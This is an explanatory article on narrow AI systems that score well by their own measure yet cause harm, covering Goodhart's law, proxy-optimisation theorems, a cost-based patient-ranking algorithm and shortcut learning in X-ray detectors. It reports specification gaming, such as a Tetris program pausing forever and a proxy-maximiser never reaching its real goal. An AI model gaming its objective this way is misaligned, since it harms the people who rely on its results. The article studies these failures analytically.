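# Narrow AI systems that do their task well and fail in the wider situation: driving, diagnosis and trading

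## Good performance on a task, harm in the wider situation

People build a narrow AI system for one task, such as driving a car, scoring a patient's risk of an illness or executing a trade, and judge it by how well it does that task. Such a system can perform well, or follow its rule exactly, and still do serious harm because the situation contains something that the task left out. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes a driverless shuttle that was behind a tractor-trailer when the truck driver began to back up very slowly to gain room to manoeuvre. The driver expected the shuttle to back up too, not knowing that nobody was at its wheel. The shuttle had no rule for the situation and could not reverse, and the two vehicles collided.

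Narrow AI contrasts with general-purpose AI, such as the language models behind chatbots. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defines narrow AI as AI that specialises in one task or a few very similar ones. Some narrow systems learn from data, and others follow hand-written rules. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI often exclude both kinds. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) leave self-driving cars out of the scope of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. They argue that even a future car that drove better than every human would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control, because it would be so narrow. They are probably right about that risk, but the shuttle ended up in a collision even though nobody had lost control of it.

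A system's *objective* is the quantity its builders want it to maximise, or the rule they give it to follow. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the thing people care about. For example, a fund that wants to sell shares without disturbing the market may track only the average price it received. The *wider situation* is everything that affects whether the outcome is good, including anything missing from the objective or from the system's model of the world, which is its internal description of its surroundings. With the shuttle, the objective may have been adequate. The gap was in the model, which presumably represented trucks but not what a truck driver would expect.

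### How the three kinds of system work

A driving system repeats four steps many times a second. It detects objects in the data from its cameras and other sensors, classifies each one (car, cyclist, pedestrian), predicts where each will be over the next few seconds, and plans a path that avoids those places. Cummings gives a simplified explanation of the classifying step, based on edges, the transitions between dark and light in an image. The software learns from tens of thousands of pictures which arrangements of edges go with which label, and each label brings in a set of rules, such as stopping if an animal is in the car's path. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a fuller account, in which the first layers of a network might pick out edges and deeper layers combine them into more complex patterns such as faces or objects. Cummings's point about the order of the steps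 holds in both accounts. Each step takes the output of the one before as given, so a wrong label leads to a wrong predicted path, and the planner can then produce a plan that fits the prediction very well but is wrong for the actual street.

A clinical risk score uses inputs from the patient's record, such as age, heart rate, temperature and laboratory results. A common type of model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ, then turns the sum into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The developers choose the weights so that the probabilities fit the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. The hospital sets a threshold, and when a patient's score passes it, the software alerts a nurse or doctor. A lower threshold catches more of the patients who will fall ill but also produces more false alarms. Whether the patient benefits depends on what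 the staff do next and whether they would have done it without the alarm, so accuracy on past records is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems. Hospitals found this with the Epic sepsis model, a widely used warning score for a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Two kinds of trading algorithm matter most here. An *execution algorithm* carries out a trading decision someone has already made. A fund that wants to sell a million shares would push the price down if it offered them all at once, so the algorithm splits the order into small pieces and sells them according to a rule, such as "sell one share for every ten that other people trade". A *market-making algorithm* continuously offers both to buy and to sell. It might offer to buy a share at 10.00 and sell at 10.02, earning two cents when one trader sells to it and another buys from it. It loses money if the shares it holds fall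 in value, so its rules lower both prices when it has bought too many and withdraw all its offers when prices move sharply. Market makers supply much of a market's liquidity, the amount that people can buy or sell without moving the price much. An execution algorithm's rule usually assumes that this liquidity will be available.

Several of the best-known failures in trading and driving involve hand-written rules, with machine learning in only part of the system or none of it. The selling program in the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered in well under an hour, followed a fixed rule. Hand-written rules also played a part in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. These cases are relevant because a rule can omit something just as a learned objective can. They also have an advantage as evidence, because anyone with the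 code can read what the program would do, so nobody can blame the outcome on the obscurity of a neural network. But only learned systems can provide evidence on whether a model will pick up a pattern that nobody intended it to learn.

### Two meanings of "local"

The term "local solution", meaning one that is good nearby and bad overall, covers two different ideas when applied to a system of this kind, and they call for different remedies.

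In mathematics, a point x* is a *local optimum* of a function f if f(x*) ≥ f(x) for every x within some small distance of x*. A walker in fog who only steps uphill will stop on the nearest hilltop, which may not be the highest. Here f correctly measures what the walker wants, which is height, and a better search would find a higher point.

A better search does not help when the objective function f is itself wrong. *Turning Lemons into Reflux*, a guide to AI failures from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, mentions a Tetris algorithm that paused the game forever just before the piece that would have made it lose. If the objective is to avoid losing, no result is better than an endless pause. The algorithm had found an optimal solution, but its programmers had specified the objective badly.

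The second idea, *suboptimisation*, comes from operations research, the use of scientific methods to choose between ways of running an organisation. The danger is that one part of an organisation gets the best result by its own test while the whole ends up worse off. Charles Hitch of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, discussed the idea in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953). He argued that calculating with the wrong criterion is equivalent to answering the wrong question, and complained that analysts usually adopted the first plausible criterion that came to mind.

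Three years later, in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, Hitch (1956) considered a navy that judges the warships screening a convoy by the probability that they keep enemy submarines from getting through. Probably the surest way to score well is to leave every ship in harbour. If the analyst forbids that, the answer becomes an extremely dense screen. But dense screens mean few screens, so the navy may not be able to move enough shipping across the Atlantic. The purpose was to keep shipping flowing, which the criterion did not measure. Hitch warned against trusting any criterion that needs one added constraint after another to stop it giving absurd results.

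His RAND colleague Roland McKean applied the idea to business firms in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (1953). He wrote that a firm would like to compare its options by their effect on total profit, but it can rarely calculate that, so it uses a "proximate" criterion, an older term for a proxy. One of his examples is a sales department that maximises sales per dollar of selling expense. To use invented figures, suppose the department spends $10 on selling $1,000 of goods, a ratio of 100. Winning another order worth $500 would cost $20 and cut the overall ratio to 50, so the department turns it down, although the firm would have made money on it.

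McKean also told a joke that shows how a proxy can work for years and then fail. A motorcycle policeman outside Chicago keeps catching the same speeding motorist, who then has his car rebuilt to do 120 miles an hour. In the next chase, the policeman is closing in when the car shoots away. He judges his own speed by how fast the gap shrinks, so he concludes that his motorcycle has stopped and gets off to see what is wrong. The shrinking gap had been a fair guide to his speed as long as the car was slower than the motorcycle.

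Neither man thought suboptimisation was always a mistake. No one can optimise everything at once, and Hitch insisted that an analyst must cut problems down to a workable size and can reach sound conclusions that way, provided the low-level criterion is consistent with the higher aims. *Optimization and Suboptimization*, a mathematical treatment in *Management Science*, gives the condition for dividing a problem safely: the solution to a sub-problem is valid only if the sub-problem is separable from its environment. In the simplest case, one department chooses x, another chooses y, and the value of the whole is a sum, U(x, y) = u(x) + v(y). Each department can then maximise its own term, and the total will be as large as possible. If the sum also includes a term that depends on both choices, w(x, y), maximising u and v separately is no longer guaranteed to maximise the total.

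Principia Cybernetica Web's *The problem of suboptimization* illustrates such an interaction with catalysers, the devices that clean a car's exhaust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town has 1,000 car owners, a catalyser costs 300, and each car without one does damage worth 1 to the health of every owner, including its own. An owner who goes without saves 300 and adds 1 to his own damage, so going without is better for him whatever the others do. But if all 1,000 go without, each saves 300 and suffers damage of 1,000, which leaves him 700 worse off than if they had all bought one.

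A narrow AI system is in a similar position to one of McKean's departments, except that it has only the inputs that somebody chose for it. The head of a sales department can at least hear from factory staff that the factory is short of orders.

### The three conditions

"It did its job and something terrible happened" is an easy thing to claim after any accident. A case belongs to the pattern when it meets three conditions:

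1. The system did well by its own measure.
2. The outcome was bad by standards that its owners accept.
3. The gap between the two traces to something that the measure or the model left out.

Hitch's convoy example meets all of them. No submarine gets through the screen, the navy itself would be appalled by the lack of supplies, and the criterion left out the flow of shipping.

The measure of good performance has to be one the owners relied on before the harm occurred, because otherwise anyone could deny the pattern by redefining the task. For example, if a car's "real" task is to get everyone home alive, every fatal crash counts as bad driving. The outcome also has to be bad by the owners' own standards. When a trading program makes money at a rival's expense, the outcome is bad for the rival but is what the owners wanted, so the dispute is about values or law. An omission did not cause the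 harm if supplying what was missing, with everything else unchanged, would have led to much the same outcome. Bad luck does not count as an omission, so the pattern excludes the missed patients when a diagnostic score misses one in a hundred, as its developers said it would.

Three other kinds of failure can look similar. In a *malfunction*, the system does not do what its builders specified. For example, a cable comes loose behind a car's front camera, the image freezes, and the car drives into a parked van. In *misuse*, the system works but a person uses it to cause harm, as when a trader uses an order-placing program to flood the market with offers that he means to cancel, to mislead other buyers about the price. In *poor performance*, possibly the most common of the three, the system does its task badly. For example, a hospital buys a risk score that did hardly better than guessing in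 its trials, and it does no better in use.

Two engineering terms sharpen the contrast with malfunction. Casper and colleagues define *verification* as showing that a system meets its specification, and *validation* as ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society. The car with the loose cable fails verification, whereas a system that fits the pattern can pass every verification test its builders devise and still fail validation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "malfunctions" much more broadly, to include chatbots' fabrications and even the loss of human control over AI.

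This pattern is harder to distinguish from poor performance, and some of the most important cases are hard to classify. For example, a model may rank patients well at the hospital where its developers tested it and badly at the next one. Its results at the second hospital are poor, although the results its owners relied on when they bought it were good. We can fairly count this as an example of the pattern if the owners had sound test results and the drop comes from a difference between the hospitals that the tests left out. If the owners had seen a low score or had never tested the model, it is poor performance.

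Whether the shuttle drove well also depends on the measure used. It drove badly if the measure is avoiding collisions, but it kept to the rules its engineers gave it, and on that measure the failure was theirs for not allowing for a truck driver who expected it to give way. Cummings's account supports judging the shuttle by its rules, since she traces the crash to a missing rule and reports no fault in the machinery.

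## Objectives that leave out something that matters

Hitch's navy could improve its score at the expense of the shipping it was meant to protect. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of trade-off mathematically. It proves that, under two conditions, an optimiser that never stops will eventually push its owner's well-being below any given level.

### The model and a worked example

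The model describes the world by L attributes, each of which the owner values. Utility, U, measures how good the owner finds the whole state of the world, and it rises when any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, more of one attribute means less of another. The owner acts only through a machine and can tell it about only J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L. The machine keeps changing the world to raise a proxy for U that depends only on those J attributes, and it is free to take resources from the other attributes.

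Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but the system's objective includes only the first two. In their simulation, the designers' utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. Every other choice of two attributes also ends in a loss.

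In a smaller example with invented numbers, a scheduling program divides 100 nursing hours on a ward between tasks that the hospital records, such as giving medicines, and tasks that nobody records, such as helping patients to eat. If a is the recorded hours and b the unrecorded hours, then a + b = 100. The value to patients is U = ln a + ln b, but the proxy counts only a. The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount (0.69) each time the hours double, so the first few hours of either kind of work matter most.

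| Recorded hours, a (the proxy) | Unrecorded hours, b | Utility, ln a + ln b | Rate of change in utility per hour moved to a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90 | 6.80 | +0.09 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 | −0.09 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | −0.99 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −99.99 |

While a rises from 10 to 50, the proxy and the patients' condition improve together, so a manager who reviewed the program during that stretch would have good grounds for letting it run. When a reaches 90, the patients are no better off than at the start, although the proxy is nine times its starting value. At 99.99, the ward has 36 seconds left for all its unrecorded work, and utility keeps falling without limit as b approaches zero.

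The early gain depends on the starting point. If the ward had begun with an even split, moving even the first hour would have done harm. People tend to install a system to improve something they think they have neglected, and that is when optimising a bad proxy looks good for longest.

### When the loss has no bottom

The theorem needs two conditions. First, for any level of utility u, the set of feasible states at least as good as u must be *compact*, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own edges. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. Second, some attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall far enough before it reaches its minimum.

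The proof is short. Because the set is compact, there is a best proxy score among the states that are at least as good as u. Go to the state with that score, take a little from an omitted attribute, and spend the freed resources on a counted one. The proxy score is now higher than any state as good as u can offer. A machine that keeps pushing towards the highest possible score will eventually pass this point too, and whatever state it is then in must be worse than u. Since the argument works for every u, utility has no lower limit. On the ward, the states with utility of at least 6.80 have a highest proxy score of 90, so a program that gets a to 91 must have taken utility below 6.80, whatever method it used. (The logarithm is undefined at zero, so to fit the theorem strictly one would treat ln a and ln b as the attributes.)

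The theorem's conditions fail if the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes, with U = a + b. Utility would then be 100 however the program split the hours. Because the model allows negative amounts, the affordable states with utility of at least some u would form an endless strip, and the theorem would not apply. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, given some technical assumptions, this set is compact if returns diminish, so that each further unit of resource spent on an attribute adds less and less utility, falling towards zero. Many of the things people care about probably have diminishing returns, so this condition is not unusual.

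The condition about the minimum is more doubtful in practice. If the hospital requires at least 20 unrecorded hours, the program stops at a = 80 with a utility of 7.38, which is better than where it started. If the minimum is 5 hours, it stops at a utility of 6.16, which is worse than where it started but not catastrophic. Real quantities usually have a minimum, so "arbitrarily low" overstates what most narrow AI systems can do. An owner mainly needs to know whether the minimum is tolerable.

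### Goodhart's law

The ward is an example of *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

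*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the mechanisms behind the slogan into four types. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting the highest scores also selects for noise that raised them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. If the goal and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate who scores 20 points above average on the proxy will typically be only 10 points above average on the goal, which is still better than a random choice.

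*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves into a range where the observed relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. An instrument that under-reads wind speeds above its design limit is a good guide to storm damage only up to that limit. In *causal* Goodhart, acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal. A developer might measure the wind in a valley, then build so many windmills there that the wind drops, or a teacher might raise students' grades by altering them. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to claim it.

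The ward example is extremal. It has no noise and no opponent, and the formula for utility never changes. Someone who had seen only the range from 10 to 40 could have concluded that the proxy and utility always rise together, but the program then moves outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this subtype *model insufficiency*, because the owner has fitted too simple a relationship to a small part of a curve.

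### When omitted things rise with the proxy

The worked example fixes the total at 100 hours, so more time on recorded care leaves less for unrecorded care. If the old rota had wasted 40 of those hours, a better one could add 20 to each kind of care, and both would improve. This happens fairly often in practice. A driving program that leaves longer gaps to reduce collisions will probably also give a smoother ride, even though smoothness is not part of its objective.

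However, past correlation is weak evidence that the two will keep rising together. Suppose one ward has 40 hours and another has 200, and both split them evenly. In the small ward a is 20 and utility is 5.99, and in the large one a is 100 and utility is 9.21. Recorded hours and patients' welfare rise together here because a larger staff raises both. If a program raises a from 20 to 39 in the small ward without adding staff, utility drops to 3.66. This version of the example is causal Goodhart. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation in past data does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. It also warns against concluding that every proxy becomes harmful, which these mechanisms do not imply.

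*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives an exact answer for systems trained to imitate the actions that came before past successes. It considers the improvement in the true reward from imitating successes as the proxy defines them, divided by the improvement from imitating true successes. This ratio is the product of two numbers. The first compares how strongly the choice of action affects the proxy and the true reward, and it is never negative. The second is the correlation, across the actions available in the present situation, between how good each action is for the proxy and how good it is for the true reward. The sign of that correlation therefore determines whether the proxy helps or harms. On the ward, the correlation is positive at a = 10 and negative at a = 90, so the manager could not learn about the later stage by testing the proxy at the start.

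Majka and El-Mhamdi look at selection instead of training. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error, and ask what happens to the average of G as they keep only cases with a higher and higher M. If G and ξ both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the average of G among cases where M exceeds a high threshold m is approximately

m × (Var G + Cov) / (Var G + Var ξ + 2 Cov),

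where Var is a variance and Cov is the covariance of G and ξ, a measure of how far they rise together. With variances of 4 and 1 and no covariance, the result is 0.8m, so the goal keeps rising at four-fifths of the pace of the threshold. Meanwhile, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this *benign* Goodhart, and it means that a vanishing correlation is not in itself a sign of harm.

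Their result assumes that the goal, G, varies more than the error, ξ. Without that assumption, the coefficient of m in the same formula can be negative if G and ξ have a strong negative correlation, which can happen when they compete for a fixed budget. For example, if G has a variance of 1, ξ has a variance of 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m, so the goal falls as the proxy rises.

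The answer also depends on how often extreme errors occur (the tail of the error's distribution), as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had already proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. If extreme errors are much more common than extremely good cases, most of the top scores come from errors. More optimisation then either does nothing for the goal, which they call *weak* Goodhart, or harms it, which they call *strong* Goodhart. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. For one setting of their error distribution, doubling the threshold cuts the goal's average value to a quarter of what it was.

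The size of an error in the proxy is a poor predictor of the harm it causes. Many systems learn by making an action more likely when its score is above the current average. For such systems, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a wrong score is usually harmless if it is below the average at the start of training, because training generally moves away from that action. The exception is when the action is actually the best one. The errors to check are therefore those that raise a bad action's score above the average.

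A small error in the reward can be enough to make a system fail at its real goal. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the true reward comes only from reaching a final goal, after which the system spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy reward used in its place also gives a twentieth of that amount for each step spent at a useful halfway point. With invented numbers, if the goal gives 100 and the wait is 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns roughly 0.1 per step, while staying at the halfway point earns 5. A system that maximises the proxy therefore stays at the halfway point forever and never earns any true reward.

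These results are all about mathematical models. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how common heavy-tailed errors are in real applications. Without it, nobody can use the theorems to estimate how often proxies become harmful in hospitals or markets.

### A proxy in use: medical costs and medical need

The best-documented case in a working system is probably software that chose patients for "care management" programmes in the United States. These programmes give people with complex health needs extra appointments and extra attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to allocate them, and by industry estimates such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, predictions and objective of one widely used tool, together with records of what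 happened to the patients afterwards. Outsiders rarely see this information.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with predicted costs above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

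The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients at the 97th percentile had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at a given score. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so a score that predicted cost accurately had to understate how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. To explain the lower costs, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that make it harder for poor patients to get care, and to discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors.

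The case shows that what a proxy omits may not rise along with it. Obermeyer and colleagues stress that cost and illness are highly correlated, yet the algorithm still put healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black ones. This is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart. Cost depends on both illness and access to care, so a hospital that selects for high cost also selects for good access. Unlike ordinary noise, the errors fall mainly on one group instead of averaging out.

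Obermeyer and colleagues then changed the label, the quantity an algorithm learns to predict. They trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. One predicted total costs, one predicted the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. In the highest-risk group, Black patients made up 14.1% under the model for total costs and 26.7% under the model for chronic conditions. The conditions model was worse at identifying expensive patients. Those it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model. Otherwise the models performed similarly, so an analyst who looked only at overall accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one.

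Healthcare Dive reported that a further simulation with a health-based label reduced the bias by 84%. According to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*, the original algorithm had failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions in Black patients.

Doctors made the final decisions for most referred patients, but they corrected little of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing randomly among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores would have produced 26.9%.

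The algorithm did well by its own measure, so the case meets the first of the three conditions. The third has unusually good support, because the researchers supplied what was missing, kept the training method the same and got a different result. The owners' standards are more open to argument. The programmes existed partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice to predict costs reasonable. But the algorithm's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs. The programmes also save money mainly by preventing medical crises, so total cost is an imprecise target even for an owner who cares only about the budget. The study measured who would get the extra help, but it did not follow the patients who missed out to see how much worse they fared.

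This evidence supports Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument about omission. The algorithm ranked patients for a limited number of places, so a place given to a healthier patient was unavailable to a sicker one. The evidence does not test their claim about endless optimisation, because nothing in the system kept optimising further year after year.

### Limiting side effects and updating the proxy

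Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the machine leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Utility can then change only through the attributes that the proxy counts, so, with a suitable proxy, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. On the ward this is safe but not much use. All the hours are already taken, so holding b at 90 also holds a at 10, and the program can change nothing. It could make improvements if some hours were being wasted, or if the proxy counted two kinds of work and the program could trade one for the other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is difficult to tell a machine not to disturb a large set of things that nobody has listed.

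The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each review, the owner makes the proxy count the attributes that would gain the most utility from a little more resource. At a = 10, an extra hour is worth about 1/10 in recorded work and 1/90 in unrecorded work, so the proxy should count recorded work. At a = 50 the two are equal and the manager should stop the program. This remedy is guaranteed to work only if the machine wastes nothing. If the machine might destroy a large amount of something omitted for a tiny gain in the proxy, switching it off at once gives the best guarantee available. Reviews must also be frequent enough. A manager who next looks at a = 90 has missed the peak, and a program that sells shares in proportion to trading volume can pass its peak within minutes. In theory, combining the two remedies works better still, because the process then converges on the best possible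 state.

Updating the proxy also requires an owner who can see what it omits. In the model, the owner sees the whole state of the world but cannot describe all of it to the machine. On the ward, some hours go unrecorded, so the manager may not know when 50 has passed. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was better placed, because its records contained diagnoses and test results as well as bills. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity for spotting a distorted label, though it can only choose among recorded outcomes. Its developers report that 1,024 patients' records, 3% of those available, were enough to pick the least biased of three labels: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions.

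An owner who cannot see what is missing can still limit how far the system goes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also proves that, however little information there is, some proxy will still improve on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are sufficiently limited. On the ward, a program allowed to move at most 40 hours would go from 10 to 50, the best point. The manager would need some luck to choose 40, but any limit below 80 would leave the patients better off than at the start.

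## Patterns that hold only where the model was trained

The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied accurately predicted the wrong quantity. A model can also fail when its developers choose the right quantity, because it may base its predictions on a pattern that holds only where it was trained.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between a model's training data and the cases it is used on. A model trained at one hospital may be used at another that has older patients, different scanners or fewer cases of the disease. The Epic sepsis model's accuracy varied between hospitals, and a driving system has a similar problem on roads or in weather its designers did not plan for. A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, which prints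 a small mark in the corner of the image. A model can then do well at detecting pneumonia by detecting the mark. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, demographic imbalances and hospital workflows as possible sources of shortcuts.

### Two models with the same test score

Developers usually train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. This is a good check for *overfitting*, where a model fits the peculiarities of its training cases and does badly on new ones. But if all the data comes from the same hospitals, the training and test cases reflect the same machines and habits, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test. Testing on more of these cases gives a more precise estimate of how the model performs at those hospitals, but no information about how it will perform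 at another hospital that buys it.

In an invented example, Hospital A has 100 patients with pneumonia and 100 without. A shadow on the lung appears in 90 of the patients with pneumonia and 10 of the others. The portable machine's mark appears at the same rates, and within each group the mark and the shadow are unrelated. At Hospital B the shadow is just as informative, but staff use the portable machine for half the patients in each group. One model uses only the shadow, one uses only the mark, and a third gives a point for each. The table compares them by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

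| Model | AUROC at Hospital A | AUROC at Hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow only | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mark only | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Shadow and mark | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The first two rows are an example of *underspecification*, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the term in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The same training procedure can produce many models that have equal test scores but behave differently in use. Hospital A's test results would give a developer no reason to prefer a model that relies on the shadow to one that relies on the mark.

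The third row is a worse problem because a developer who picks the model with the highest test score will get one that does worse at Hospital B than relying on the shadow alone. With underspecification, the developer can add a requirement, such as "ignore the corners of the image", without lowering the score at the hospital where the model was trained. But when the shortcut adds real information there, removing it lowers that score, and buyers will probably judge the product by it.

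### Pneumonia and the hospital an X-ray came from

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested for this effect in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested each network on new images from all three sources.

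The network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined score was probably higher because the hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia labels, at 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images.

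A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, regardless of how their lungs looked, scored 0.861 on the combined set. It scored this high because about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. If we pick one image with pneumonia and one without at random, the rule ranks them correctly 73% of the time. Another 25% of the time, both images come from the same hospital, which is a tie. Counting each tie as half gives a total of about 0.86.

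To exploit this, a network has to recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained another network to do that, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. Some of the clues were metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but other parts of the image also held clues. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions per image were individually enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

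The strongest evidence comes from an experiment that varied only how common pneumonia was at each of two hospitals. The researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on new images from both hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
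| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital did not help predict the disease, the balanced network did equally well at the training hospitals and in Indiana. As the hospital became more predictive, scores at the training hospitals rose but scores in Indiana did not. A buyer who compared the five networks by their scores at the training hospitals would have ranked the balanced one last, although it scored highest in Indiana.

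The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the lowest score runs from 0.552 to 0.730, so the evidence that the home scores were inflated is stronger than the evidence that the shortcut made the networks worse in Indiana. Mount Sinai's labels were also looser than the others, because they counted cases in which a radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. No hospital was using these networks to treat patients, so the study shows how the failure works but doesn't document any harm.

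### COVID-19 detectors and the limits of outside testing

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups built COVID-19 detectors from datasets in which all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks learned. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study the following year (Allen School, 2021).

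DeGrave and colleagues first trained networks on a dataset that combined 408 positive images, taken from figures in scientific publications and from websites, with 112,120 negative images from NIH. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers had expected a dataset drawn entirely from Valencia to contain fewer shortcuts. Networks trained on one also did well on new images from Valencia and badly on images from elsewhere, possibly because the negative images came from a single hospital, while the positive ones came from several hospitals and a different period.

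The researchers checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the published images may have shown obvious disease, while some of the Spanish patients may have had a positive test and clear lungs.

To identify the shortcuts, the researchers mapped the parts of each image that most influenced the result. These maps often highlighted the left and right markers and the edges of the image, as well as the lungs. To test whether the markers mattered, the researchers edited images by hand. In one pair of X-rays, they swapped the markers on the positive and negative images. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 random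 swaps of same-sized patches, only about four raised the negative image's odds by more, and none lowered the positive image's odds by more. This is better evidence than the maps, because the researchers changed the marker and measured the effect.

Testing at another hospital exposed these shortcuts, but it will miss any shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex equally well at new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a detector could use sex to improve its results at both. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. That conclusion is less secure than the marker result, because they showed that such features were available at the second site but didn't measure how much the detectors gained from them.

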